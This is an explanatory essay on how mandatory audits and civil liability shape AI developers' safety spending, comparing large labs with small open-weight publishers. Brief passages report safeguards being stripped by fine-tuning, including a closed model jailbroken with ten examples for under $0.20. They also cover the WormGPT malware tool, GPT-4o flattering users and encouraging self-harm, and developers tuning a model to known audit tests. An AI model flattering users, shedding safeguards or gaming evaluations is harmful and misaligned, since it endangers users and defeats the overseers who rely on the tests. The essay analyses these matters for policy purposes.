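# Mandatory Audits and Civil Liability for AI Developers: How the Two Work Together

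## Audits, lawsuits and two kinds of AI developer

A mandatory audit is a legally required examination of a developer's safety measures, carried out by someone independent of the developer before any harm occurs. Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed, which victims enforce by suing. Governments have long used both on industries that can injure strangers, such as chemicals, medicines and nuclear power, and legislators are now applying them to the companies and groups that build artificial intelligence (AI). How well the two work together depends a good deal on the developer. A rich company that runs its models on its own computers is in a very different position from a small group that puts a model online for anyone to download.

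### Why a developer left alone spends too little

An AI developer can make harm less likely or less severe by testing a model for dangerous abilities, filtering its training data, blocking harmful requests or delaying a release. Economists call spending on such measures "care". The developer pays for care, but much of the benefit goes to other people, such as those whose bank accounts thieves would otherwise have emptied. A developer that weighs only its own costs and revenues ignores this benefit and so spends too little on care.

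Customers correct part of the problem because they will pay more for a product that does not embarrass them, but even for them the correction is incomplete. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which bear the cost when it gives toxic or unqualified answers. The provider and the firms bargain over the fee, so the provider collects only part of the gain from a safer model and may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. People outside the market have no fee to bargain over, so the shortfall is probably larger for them.

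In principle, potential victims could pay a developer to be careful. *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey by the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell, gives the classic example of a factory whose smoke does $1,000 of harm that a $100 scrubber would prevent. The neighbours would gain by buying the scrubber themselves. But such bargains fail when victims are too numerous to organise, when they do not know who will injure them, or when they do not know that they are at risk. All three obstacles apply to a person whose bank details a criminal will steal next year with the help of an AI model.

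### How each tool tries to correct this

With a mandatory audit, a regulator sets a safety standard, meaning a minimum level of care, and an auditor checks whether the developer meets it. A developer that falls short is barred from releasing the model or must pay a penalty. The standard applies before anyone is hurt and regardless of how much money the developer has. But an audit gives developers no reason to exceed the standard, and regulators who know little about the risk may set it badly.

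Liability lets the developer choose how much care to take and makes it pay for the resulting harm. The two main rules are strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm it caused whether or not it was careless, and negligence, under which it pays only if it took less than reasonable care.

Shavell's survey sets out the arithmetic. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The cost to society is then

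*x + p(x)h*,

and the right amount of care is whatever makes this total smallest. Take an invented release that could do $10 million of harm. With no safety work the chance of harm is 10%; $300,000 of testing lowers it to 4%, and $600,000 lowers it to 3%. The three totals are $1 million, $700,000 and $900,000, so $300,000 is the right amount to spend. A developer that never pays for harm spends nothing. Under strict liability the developer faces the same totals as society and chooses $300,000. Under negligence, if courts treat $300,000 as reasonable care, the developer also spends $300,000, because it then owes nothing, whereas spending nothing would expose it to $1 million of expected damages.

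The two rules therefore produce the same care in this simple case, although negligence demands more of the courts, which must work out what reasonable care was and what the developer actually did. Under negligence, victims bear the remaining $400,000 of expected harm, so the developer will go ahead with any release that earns it more than $300,000, even though the full cost is $700,000. Strict liability makes the developer bear the full cost, which prevents releases that aren't worth it but can also stop a release that ought to happen. A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from something worth millions to its users, and might drop it rather than bear a cost of $700,000. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) raises this worry about liability in general and considers strict liability the more dangerous rule in this respect.

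Negligence is the usual rule in the United States, and it already applies to AI developers. Strict liability covers a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts are reluctant to add to the list and typically decline to apply strict liability to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. That last limit could matter a great deal for a model that other people have downloaded.

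Audits and liability are both judged by their effect on welfare, meaning the benefits of AI to everyone minus the costs of care, harm, audits and lawsuits. Either tool can make AI safer and still reduce welfare if it costs more than the harm it prevents or eliminates models that were worth having.

### The large lab and the small open-weight publisher

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of release options. Some developers keep a model entirely private. Others let outsiders send requests to it over the internet, as Anthropic did with Claude 4. Others publish the weights, as the research collaboration BigScience did with BLOOM. A model with downloadable weights is called "open-weight", but it is not necessarily open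 source, because the developer may withhold the training code and data.

The stylised large lab has substantial assets and runs its models on computers it controls. It keeps logs of use and can add a filter, close an account or withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this episode to show what a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights.

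The small open-weight publisher has few assets and may earn nothing from its model. Once people have copies, the publisher cannot recall them or see how they are used. Users can switch off any filter that came with the model. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) until it no longer refuses harmful requests. If the publisher corrects a flaw, the correction helps only those who install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close it again.

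Nearly all the care an open-weight publisher can take therefore comes before release. Casper and colleagues list the main options: removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing what it can do after tampering, and giving access in stages. One method of filtering data used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model. Several research teams greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks by filtering, but another found it ineffective on an OpenAI model. A determined user can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning, so the publisher can make misuse harder but cannot rule it out. An audit just before release can cover most of the care the publisher will ever take. The same audit of a large lab's hosted model covers only the start, because much of the lab's care consists of monitoring the model and intervening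 for as long as it is in service.

Closed models can also lose their safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, with as few as ten training examples and for less than $0.20. A lab can at least monitor such a service or shut it down.

The two stylised developers differ in both size and openness, but these are separate matters. Meta, for example, is one of the richest companies in the world and has published the weights of many models. Its licence forbade military use, but users allegedly used the models for military purposes anyway, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that licence terms give little practical protection after release. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty version of GPT-4o, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model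 with more than 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Some small firms keep their weights private and sell access, so they have logs and can shut the model off, but they have little money. A developer's size mostly determines whether it could pay what a court awards, while its openness determines what it can do after release and affects whether a victim can trace the harm back to it. Findings about small firms in other industries therefore apply to open-weight publishers only where money explains those findings.

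### Shavell's four considerations

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations for deciding when a government should regulate safety in advance and when it should rely on lawsuits: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who do harm could pay for it in full, whether anyone would sue them, and how much administration costs. He argued that society's actual choices fit these considerations reasonably well, with everyday accidents left mainly to liability and serious health and environmental hazards regulated. He supported this with examples rather than measurements, so the considerations are best used as a list of what to look at.

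The first consideration is who knows more about the risk. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) uses the example of a man who cuts down a tree in his backyard. He knows far better than any regulator whether it might hit the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to let him decide and make him pay for any damage. Where judging a risk takes medical or ecological expertise, the regulator may know more. Both situations arise with AI. A large lab has seen its own test results and usage logs, which a regulator has not, but a government specialist in biological weapons may be better at judging how much a model's answer would help an attacker. A small publisher knows its model but not how people use it, and it is unlikely to employ such a specialist, so the argument for trusting its judgement is weaker.

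The second consideration is ability to pay. A party that could not pay the damages a court might award is "judgment-proof", and the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter it. Relatively low damages would put the small publisher in this position. A large lab would be in it too if the harm were big enough, since, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, a court cannot collect more than a company has. A required standard does not depend on the developer's ability to pay damages.

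Third, liability does little to deter a developer that doesn't expect to be sued. Victims may be unable to tell what caused their harm. Shavell's example is lung cancer, which might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Harm may also appear only years later, or be spread among so many victims that none finds it worthwhile to sue. Someone whose password is stolen may never learn that an AI model played a part. If the thief used a hosted model, the lab's logs may contain some evidence. If the thief used an open-weight model, several parties in different countries may have modified it first, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible.

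Liability seems to have lower administrative costs than audits, because courts and lawyers cost money only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to pay to inspect harmless and dangerous systems alike. This difference matters a lot in AI because, according to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and nobody could sensibly audit them all. Any audit law therefore needs a threshold, but one based on the computing power used in training will miss small models and dangerous modifications that need little computing power. Lawsuits are also expensive once they begin. Shavell's (2008) dictionary entry *Liability for accidents* cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for each dollar that reaches a victim.

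### Three decisions, and what each tool may do to them

Audits and liability can each change three of a developer's decisions: how much care to take, whether to stay in business, and whether to release weights openly. The question is whether using both tools leaves welfare higher than using one or neither, once both kinds of developer have adjusted all three decisions. The entries below are hypotheses that evidence from AI or older industries could overturn.

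| Decision | Audit, large lab | Audit, small open-weight publisher | Liability, large lab | Liability, small open-weight publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Up, as far as the standard | Up, if the law covers it | Up, perhaps beyond the standard | Little change |
| Staying in business | Little change | Less likely | Little change | Unclear |
| Open release | Somewhat less likely | Less likely, or later | Less likely | Little change if it has nothing to lose |

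An audit of a given model costs about the same whoever owns it, so it weighs more on a publisher with no revenue. In Tsoy's model of a commercial provider, a minimum safety level raises investment in safety, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Audits may also discourage open release in particular. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators should set more cautious limits for open-weight models because the developer can't correct a mistake after release. Liability gives a large lab a motive to keep its weights private, since otherwise it might have to pay for misuse it can no longer stop. One entry is "unclear" because a publisher with no assets can ignore the threat of a lawsuit, while one with modest savings may decide that releasing a free model is not worth the risk of losing them.

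Audits and liability together can make large labs more careful, drive some small publishers away, and still raise welfare. Suppose, for illustration, that labs spend an extra $20 million on care, which prevents $100 million of expected harm, and that audits cost $10 million. Suppose also that the publishers who leave had been producing $30 million more in benefits than in harm. Welfare then rises by $40 million. If that last figure were $90 million, welfare would fall by $20 million. The effects have the directions shown in the table in both cases and differ only in size.

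Those amounts are hard to estimate on the publishers' side. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model directly, let a hospital keep patient data on its own premises, and let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Little of this benefit appears in anyone's revenue. Some publishers may do more harm than good, and their departure would be a gain. A departure may also change less than expected, because users can turn to another supplier. Gomes argues that restrictions on open models push demand towards foreign providers and informal channels. Much of the evidence for this concerns the smuggling of computer chips, which is only indirectly relevant to models that anyone can copy. If the argument is right, though, both the benefits and the harms of a model would partly continue after its publisher withdrew it.

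## How liability affects developers who can pay and those who cannot

### The developer's choice under strict liability

In his 1983 model, Shavell works out how much care strict liability produces when victims might not sue or the party responsible might be unable to pay in full. Let *q* be the chance that someone sues a developer that has done harm, and let *y* be the developer's assets. A developer that loses a lawsuit pays either the full harm *h* or everything it has, whichever is smaller: in symbols, min(*h*, *y*). It therefore chooses the care *x* that minimises

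*x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)*,

whereas the cost to society is *x + p(x)h*.

The two expressions differ only in that the developer's has *q*·min(*h*, *y*) in place of *h*, so the developer takes the care that would be right for a smaller accident. Society gains from extra care until the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected harm, which happens when −*p′(x)h* = 1, where −*p′(x)* is the reduction in the chance of harm from spending one more dollar. The developer stops when −*p′(x)*·*q*·min(*h*, *y*) = 1. Because each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, the developer spends too little whenever *q*·min(*h*, *y*) is less than *h*. It spends the right amount only if victims are certain to sue (*q* = 1) and it could pay them in full (*y* is at least *h*).

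Once the harm *h* exceeds the developer's assets *y*, min(*h*, *y*) equals *y*. A larger harm then doesn't increase what the developer could lose, so the developer takes no more care as the potential harm grows.

The invented release from the previous section, which could do $10 million of harm, illustrates both points. The first $300,000 of testing cuts the risk from 10% to 4%, so it is worth spending only for a developer that stands to lose at least $5 million. A developer with $4 million would save only $240,000 in expected damages, so it spends nothing. A developer with $20 million spends the $300,000. If the harm would instead be $100 million, it would be best for society if the developer spent $600,000, because the extra $300,000 would cut the risk from 4% to 3% and prevent $1 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose only its $20 million, so the extra testing would save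 it just $200,000, and it would still spend $300,000, even if the harm were $1 billion.

All this assumes that the developer knows how dangerous its model is. Shavell also considers parties that misjudge the risk. Those that underestimate it take even less care, while those that overestimate it make up some of the shortfall in care. A publisher that does not know how useful its model would be to a criminal could easily underestimate the risk.

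### Negligence and limited assets

Negligence can work better than strict liability on a developer with limited assets, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence. Testing reduces the $4 million developer's chance of paying damages from 10% to 4% under strict liability, and to zero under negligence. Under negligence, if the developer skips the tests, it expects to pay $400,000 in damages, so it prefers to spend the $300,000 on testing. In this example, any developer with more than $3 million in assets would test under negligence, while only those with more than $5 million would test under strict liability.

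A firm generally meets the court's standard of care unless doing so costs more than the combined cost of care and damages it would expect under strict liability. Alberini and Austin (1999) take this rule from the economist Tom Tietenberg in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*.

This advantage is fragile because a negligence claim is harder to win. Alberini and Austin explain that in cases about polluted land, a state agency relying on negligence has to show that the polluter did something wrong, which takes more investigation and leaves fewer parties it can hold liable. If the same difficulty reduced the chance of a successful claim against the $4 million developer to 70%, skipping the tests would cost it only $280,000 in expected damages, and it would skip them. The advantage also depends on the developer being able to guess what a court will regard as reasonable. According to van der Merwe and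 colleagues, there is little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, although courts give weight to industry standards and to violations of safety statutes.

Neither rule gives a publisher with $50,000 much reason to test. Its expected damages without testing are at most $5,000, a tiny fraction of what the tests would cost.

### What lowers the chance of a lawsuit over open weights

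For a large lab that hosts its own model, both *q* and *y* are fairly high when the harm is of ordinary size. The lab can also limit *h* by withdrawing a model that has started to cause harm. Shavell's formula leaves out this form of care, because care in the formula changes only the probability of harm. An open-weight publisher can't withdraw the copies already in circulation, so harm may accumulate for as long as they circulate, but the publisher can spend its assets on damages only once.

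The first difficulty in suing an open-weight publisher is tracing the harm to its model. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) mentions WormGPT, a tool built from the open model GPT-J that criminals have used to write malware and convincing phishing emails. A firm that lost money to one of these emails would have to discover that WormGPT wrote it and that WormGPT came from GPT-J. It would then have to show that the thief could not have done nearly as well without GPT-J. Most victims would probably give up long before that, or pursue the thief instead.

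The publisher has further defences if someone modified the model after release. It can argue that whoever fine-tuned the model supplied the dangerous ability or removed the safeguard that would have prevented the harm. It can also argue that the criminal's decision breaks the causal link between the release and the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts now tend to accept this argument only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. AI researchers and companies have warned publicly about misuse for years, so it is hard to call misuse unforeseeable. Even so, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society. State courts could split over AI developers in the same way.

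Licences protect developers less than they may seem to, because a disclaimer binds only the people who accept it. In *Tainted Source Code* (2025), the law professor Bryan Choi writes that open-source software has long escaped tort liability (liability for wrongful injury), partly because its licence terms have been hard to dislodge and partly because volunteers do the work for free, in scattered groups and often anonymously. But Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the duty to take reasonable care does not come from contract, and that a company owes it to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. A disclaimer may therefore defeat a claim by a business that downloaded the model, but not a claim by the victim of a phishing email, who never accepted the licence.

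Because a victim must overcome all of these obstacles, *q* can be very low even if no single one is decisive. If a victim had an even chance of overcoming each of three obstacles, *q* would be one in eight. A company as rich as Meta would then expect to pay only $1.25 million each time a model did $10 million of harm. That isn't enough to justify $300,000 of testing under either liability rule, so publishing weights can weaken the incentives of a company that could easily pay. For a small publisher, making lawsuits easier would achieve little on its own. Even if victims always sued, a publisher with $100,000 would save only $6,000 by doing the tests.

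### Whether open models should be exempt

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving code or a model to the public may be generous and very useful but does not remove the ordinary reasons for requiring people to take care. On this view, a court should treat an open model like any other and ask whether its developer was careful enough. Some supporters of open models want the law to exempt their publishers, an idea Choi compares to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits by the people they injured and that he calls discredited. Atkinson (2025) also concludes that open-source developers should meet the same legal and ethical standards as everyone else, and considers the talk of "democratization" and "innovation" in requests for exemptions largely unsubstantiated.

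The opposing argument starts with the publisher's lack of control. Nobel and colleagues point out that a vetoed California bill would have imposed post-release duties that no open-weight developer could have fulfilled. Liability raises the same problem, because making a publisher pay for harm it can't prevent won't make it more careful but may stop it from publishing. Opponents can also appeal to tradition in ordinary open-source software, where, according to a Lawfare article, the majority opinion is that developers should bear no legal responsibility for the software they create and distribute. The article treats that opinion as deserving scrutiny.

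A publisher's lack of control is a good objection to some kinds of liability, but it is weak grounds for immunity. Under negligence, a court would ask what the publisher could reasonably have done before release, and it could also ask whether the publisher's choice to give up control was reasonable. Strict liability is harder to defend because it would make the publisher pay for misuse that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Choi's position is therefore compatible with the facts Nobel and colleagues describe, provided the rule is negligence. In practice, an exemption would matter mainly for companies that have money, because publishers without money are hard to deter whatever the law is.

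### Harm too large for any company to pay for

Shavell noted in 1983 that even large firms can often do harm that is great relative to their assets, and several chemical and mining companies have since done so. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, report that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura for cleaning up pollution. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

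An AI catastrophe could do far more damage than a developer could pay for. Suppose a lab has $500 billion in assets and its model could help someone start a pandemic that would do $10 trillion of damage. A safeguard that lowered the chance of this by one in 10,000 would save society $1 billion in expected harm, but it would reduce the lab's expected damages by only $50 million. If the safeguard cost $100 million, liability would not give the lab enough reason to buy it. The lab's managers might still buy it for other reasons, such as not wanting to die in the pandemic themselves.

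The true figure for *y* may also be lower than the lab's value before a catastrophe. Much of an AI company's value comes from the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe involving its own model could destroy those expectations before any victim reached court. Van der Merwe and colleagues also observe that judges sometimes limit damages because they regard "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability as unfair. The lab's incentive would then depend on the judge's limit, even if the lab could pay more.

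### Could a firm close to bankruptcy be too careful?

In 1990 the economist T. Randolph Beard challenged the conclusion that firms with limited assets always take too little care. His argument depends on where the money for care comes from. In Shavell's formula, spending on care leaves the developer's assets unchanged. Suppose instead that a developer starts with *y* and pays for care out of it, so that *y − x* remains for victims. If victims are certain to sue and the harm is larger than what remains, the developer minimises

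*x + p(x)(y − x)*.

A dollar spent on care now costs the developer only 1 − *p(x)* dollars on average, because with probability *p(x)* it would have lost that dollar to victims anyway. The developer still has less at stake than society does, which leads it to take less care, but the lower cost of care leads it to take more. The second effect is larger if the developer's remaining assets are between (1 − *p(x)*)*h* and *h*. With a harm of $10 million and a 4% chance of an accident, that range is $9.6 million to $10 million.

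Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, reply that sensible owners would not leave spare cash in the firm. If an accident would bankrupt the company, any profit it keeps is at risk, and nothing compensates the owners for that risk. They do better to pay themselves a dividend immediately. Because they could have taken home any money spent on care, they again bear its full cost, and the firm takes too little care. Van ’t Veld and colleagues also object that Beard's result requires the firm to fix its level of care for some period. The shorter the period, the less likely an accident is within it, and the narrower the range of assets in which the firm takes too much care. The range disappears if the firm can adjust its care continuously.

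The first objection assumes a company financed entirely by shareholders. Van 't Veld and colleagues acknowledge that it does not deal with firms that buy care on credit, and it fits poorly with a non-profit group or a hobbyist who has no dividends to pay. The second objection fits a hosted model, whose developer can adjust its monitoring every day, better than an open-weight release, whose publisher makes most of its safety decisions once. Both objections might therefore fail for some open-weight publishers. But Beard's argument matters mainly for firms whose assets are almost as large as the harm they could do. A publisher with $100,000 facing a possible $10 million loss falls far short of that, as does the lab with $500 billion and a possible $10 trillion pandemic.

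### Evidence from industrial pollution

Akey and Appel tested what happens when the law protects a parent company's money from claims against its subsidiary. A 1980 US law, usually called Superfund, makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for sites on the government's priority list. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may try to collect from its parent. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when parents were liable. In some regions, parents were liable if they controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so. In others, they were liable only in limited cases, such as fraud. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had itself run the polluting facility. The ruling gave parents new protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second.

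The study covers 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. Akey and Appel compared changes at plants in the two groups of regions, allowing for differences between parents and between chemicals in each year. Toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents gained protection, relative to the other plants. The increase was about 17% at plants with publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which makes it less likely that a regional change unrelated to the ruling was the cause.

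The increase seems to have come from reduced care. Plants became less likely to modify their production processes to pollute less, by about 15% to 35% depending on the estimate, while Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment. The additional pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with poor credit scores, as the formula predicts, since a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Akey and Appel urge caution about this comparison because the groups also differed in other ways. Investors apparently expected the more exposed parents to benefit, since those parents' shares rose by roughly 1% more than those of other parents around the time of the oral arguments.

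An increase of 5% to 9% is modest, but another federal law still regulated waste at operating plants. Removing liability might have a larger effect on an AI developer that faces no such regulation. On the other hand, these subsidiaries had parent companies with lawyers and accountants who could work out what the ruling meant, while a volunteer who publishes models may not weigh liability nearly as carefully.

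Alberini and Austin studied state versions of Superfund, which differed in their liability rules. In 1987, 27 states imposed strict liability on polluters, and by 1995, 40 did. The other states relied on negligence. They measured harm by the number of people injured each year in chemical spills at plants in each state.

States with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as comparable states without it, but states with serious spill problems were also more likely to adopt it. To account for this, Alberini and Austin used each state's past spills and other characteristics to estimate how likely it was to adopt strict liability, then used this estimate in place of the actual law. Strict liability now appeared to cut injuries by about half. A separate analysis of the strict-liability states alone found a much slower improvement, of around 10% over five years. The direction of the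 effect is more believable than its size, especially as past spills may predict later injuries for reasons unrelated to the law.

The results by plant size bear most directly on limited assets. Under strict liability, a state with 1% more small plants (those with fewer than 20 employees) had 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no detectable difference. Under negligence, 1% more large plants went with 1.73% more injuries, and the number of small plants had no clear effect. This is the pattern to expect if strict liability made large firms more careful but influenced small ones less, and if negligence still had some influence on firms with modest assets. It could also mean that large firms had handed their riskiest work to small ones. In a later version of the paper, Austin and Alberini (2001) suggest that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but add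 that their number had not necessarily grown. A companion study, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, found that small firms caused a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills under strict liability, but found no such pattern for halogenated solvents.

Employee numbers are a crude measure of wealth, since a small plant may belong to a rich company. Alberini and Austin also could not match individual spills to individual firms. Some of their anecdotes give more direct evidence. Life Sciences Products, a small pesticide maker, contaminated its factory and the surrounding area. The EPA fined it $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32 and it never paid.

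Both studies are more informative about *y* than about *q*. Toxic waste often stays where someone left it, and a government agency with its own lawyers can pursue whoever was responsible. Someone harmed by an open-weight model must first find out who is responsible, usually without such help. The pollution results therefore support the prediction that a poor publisher will respond weakly to liability, but they don't estimate how much less careful a rich company becomes when it releases a model whose harms are hard to trace.

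## What a mandatory audit changes, and when auditors tell the truth

Liability gives a publisher little reason to take care if it is too poor to pay damages or if victims cannot trace the harm. A mandatory audit avoids both problems because it comes before anyone is hurt and does not depend on a lawsuit. But it works only if the auditor can find out how safe the model is and reports it honestly.

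### What the auditor examines

An auditor can check a developer against the developer's own promises or a standard someone else has set. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to do both and to examine the whole company, since a lab can do harm with a model it uses internally and never releases.

In recent practice, auditors have mostly started from the developer's own account. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR read drafts with and without redactions and asked for more evidence, in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents several times during the review. In 2026 METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks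 from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on evidence from a previous review. For the previous review, Anthropic had supplied a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and a version of the report with five passages that it removed from the public text.

An audit that checks a developer against its own promises is only as demanding as those promises. A developer that promises to "test for serious risks" can keep its word by running one poor test. Brundage and colleagues find that companies often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high and describe their safeguards vaguely. An outside standard stops developers from setting their own terms, but somebody has to know what that standard should be.

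### What the auditor needs to see

In the simplest kind of audit, the auditor has only black-box access, which means sending the model requests and reading its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this is not enough. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, and a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw. White-box access also lets auditors inspect the weights and fine-tune the model. Auditors can also ask for what the paper calls outside-the-box information, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

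An auditor's ability to fine-tune the model matters most for an open-weight release. An auditor who only sends requests tests the model with its refusals intact, but anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The auditor therefore needs to remove them before testing. OpenAI did something similar before it released gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model to increase certain dangerous abilities and let outside reviewers criticise drafts of the resulting risk assessment.

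A small open-weight publisher can easily provide this access because it is about to release the weights publicly, but a large lab has secrets to protect. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a lab had trained its model. Evaluators seldom had more than a few weeks, and companies sometimes changed the model during the test. Access has since improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review confidential evidence.

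### Who reads the report, and what happens after a failure

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary. METR (2026) followed a similar pattern when it assessed four companies. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the public report. An auditor who has read the full text can also judge whether redactions protect real secrets or hide a problem. In its 2025 review, METR concluded that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance.

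These reviews were voluntary, so a bad result had no automatic consequence. The company might correct its report. METR (2026), for example, published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text accordingly. A company might also choose not to have a review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), noted that the trust overseeing Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not. A mandatory audit removes that choice, but a failed audit matters only if the law also attaches a consequence, such as a deadline for repairs, a fine or a ban on release.

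### What an audit does to a developer

A mandatory audit can make a developer that would have spent nothing pay for the $300,000 of testing in the earlier example. But the audit standard may cover the wrong thing. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells AI to a business customer. The customer buys only if the company meets a visible requirement, such as providing documentation, and the company does no more than the requirement demands. How much it spends on preventing harm depends on how likely someone is to obtain evidence against it.

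In their numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company makes no safety effort. When the customer would find it hard to switch suppliers and there is no independent audit, the company reduces this to 37%. Easier switching brings it down to 27%, and adding independent audits brings it to zero. It reaches zero because they assumed an audit strong enough to make complete prevention worthwhile on its own. More generally, independent audits increase care even when the customer has little power over the company. But audits do this through penalties, which a company without money can't pay.

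Audits can also change behaviour by revealing information, even if the standard is undemanding. Regulators learn what to investigate, and customers learn what they are buying. A small publisher with no biologist on staff may learn that its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and decide not to release the model. A court may later use the auditor's findings.

Finally, an audit doesn't cost less for a smaller developer. If an audit cost $200,000, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.001% of it. A publisher with only $50,000 would need four times that, and might give up. Legislators can exempt small publishers, but the public then loses the extra care and the information that audits would bring.

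### How an audit can bind a developer with no assets

Suppose a release is worth *v* to its developer, in money, reputation or satisfaction. Meeting the standard costs *s* and the audit costs *a*. If the law can stop an unaudited release, the developer goes ahead only when

*v > s + a*.

This condition does not depend on the developer's assets, which limited the effect of liability. A publisher with $50,000 must find a way to pay for the tests and the audit or not release its model.

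A fine would not have the same effect, because the publisher could lose at most its $50,000. That is much less than the $300,000 cost of the tests, so it would release the model unaudited. The law therefore has to be able to stop the release. This is easy enough with a company that has offices and executives, but harder with a volunteer who can upload a file in minutes, perhaps anonymously and from another country. Governments would probably have to require websites that host models to refuse unaudited ones above some level of danger, and some publishers would still find other ways to distribute them.

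The audit also has to come before an open release, since afterwards the auditor can only warn people. Open weights are easier to audit in one respect, though, because the published file stays the same. Brundage and colleagues point out that labs constantly change their hosted systems, so an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Better fine-tuning methods may still draw more capability out of published weights later.

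### When the audited firm pays the auditor

Firms usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who gives a bad report may lose the client, while one known for leniency may attract more. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to prevent accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. AI evaluators also depend on developers for access, and one that publishes an embarrassing result may not get to test the next model.

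*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. An auditor who files false reports can lose certification. But before the trial, everyone involved agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

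The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
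- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too and found that auditors had often misreported pollution. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, when only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely passed 29% of readings.

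The new system reduced false passes by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Some cheating continued, as auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

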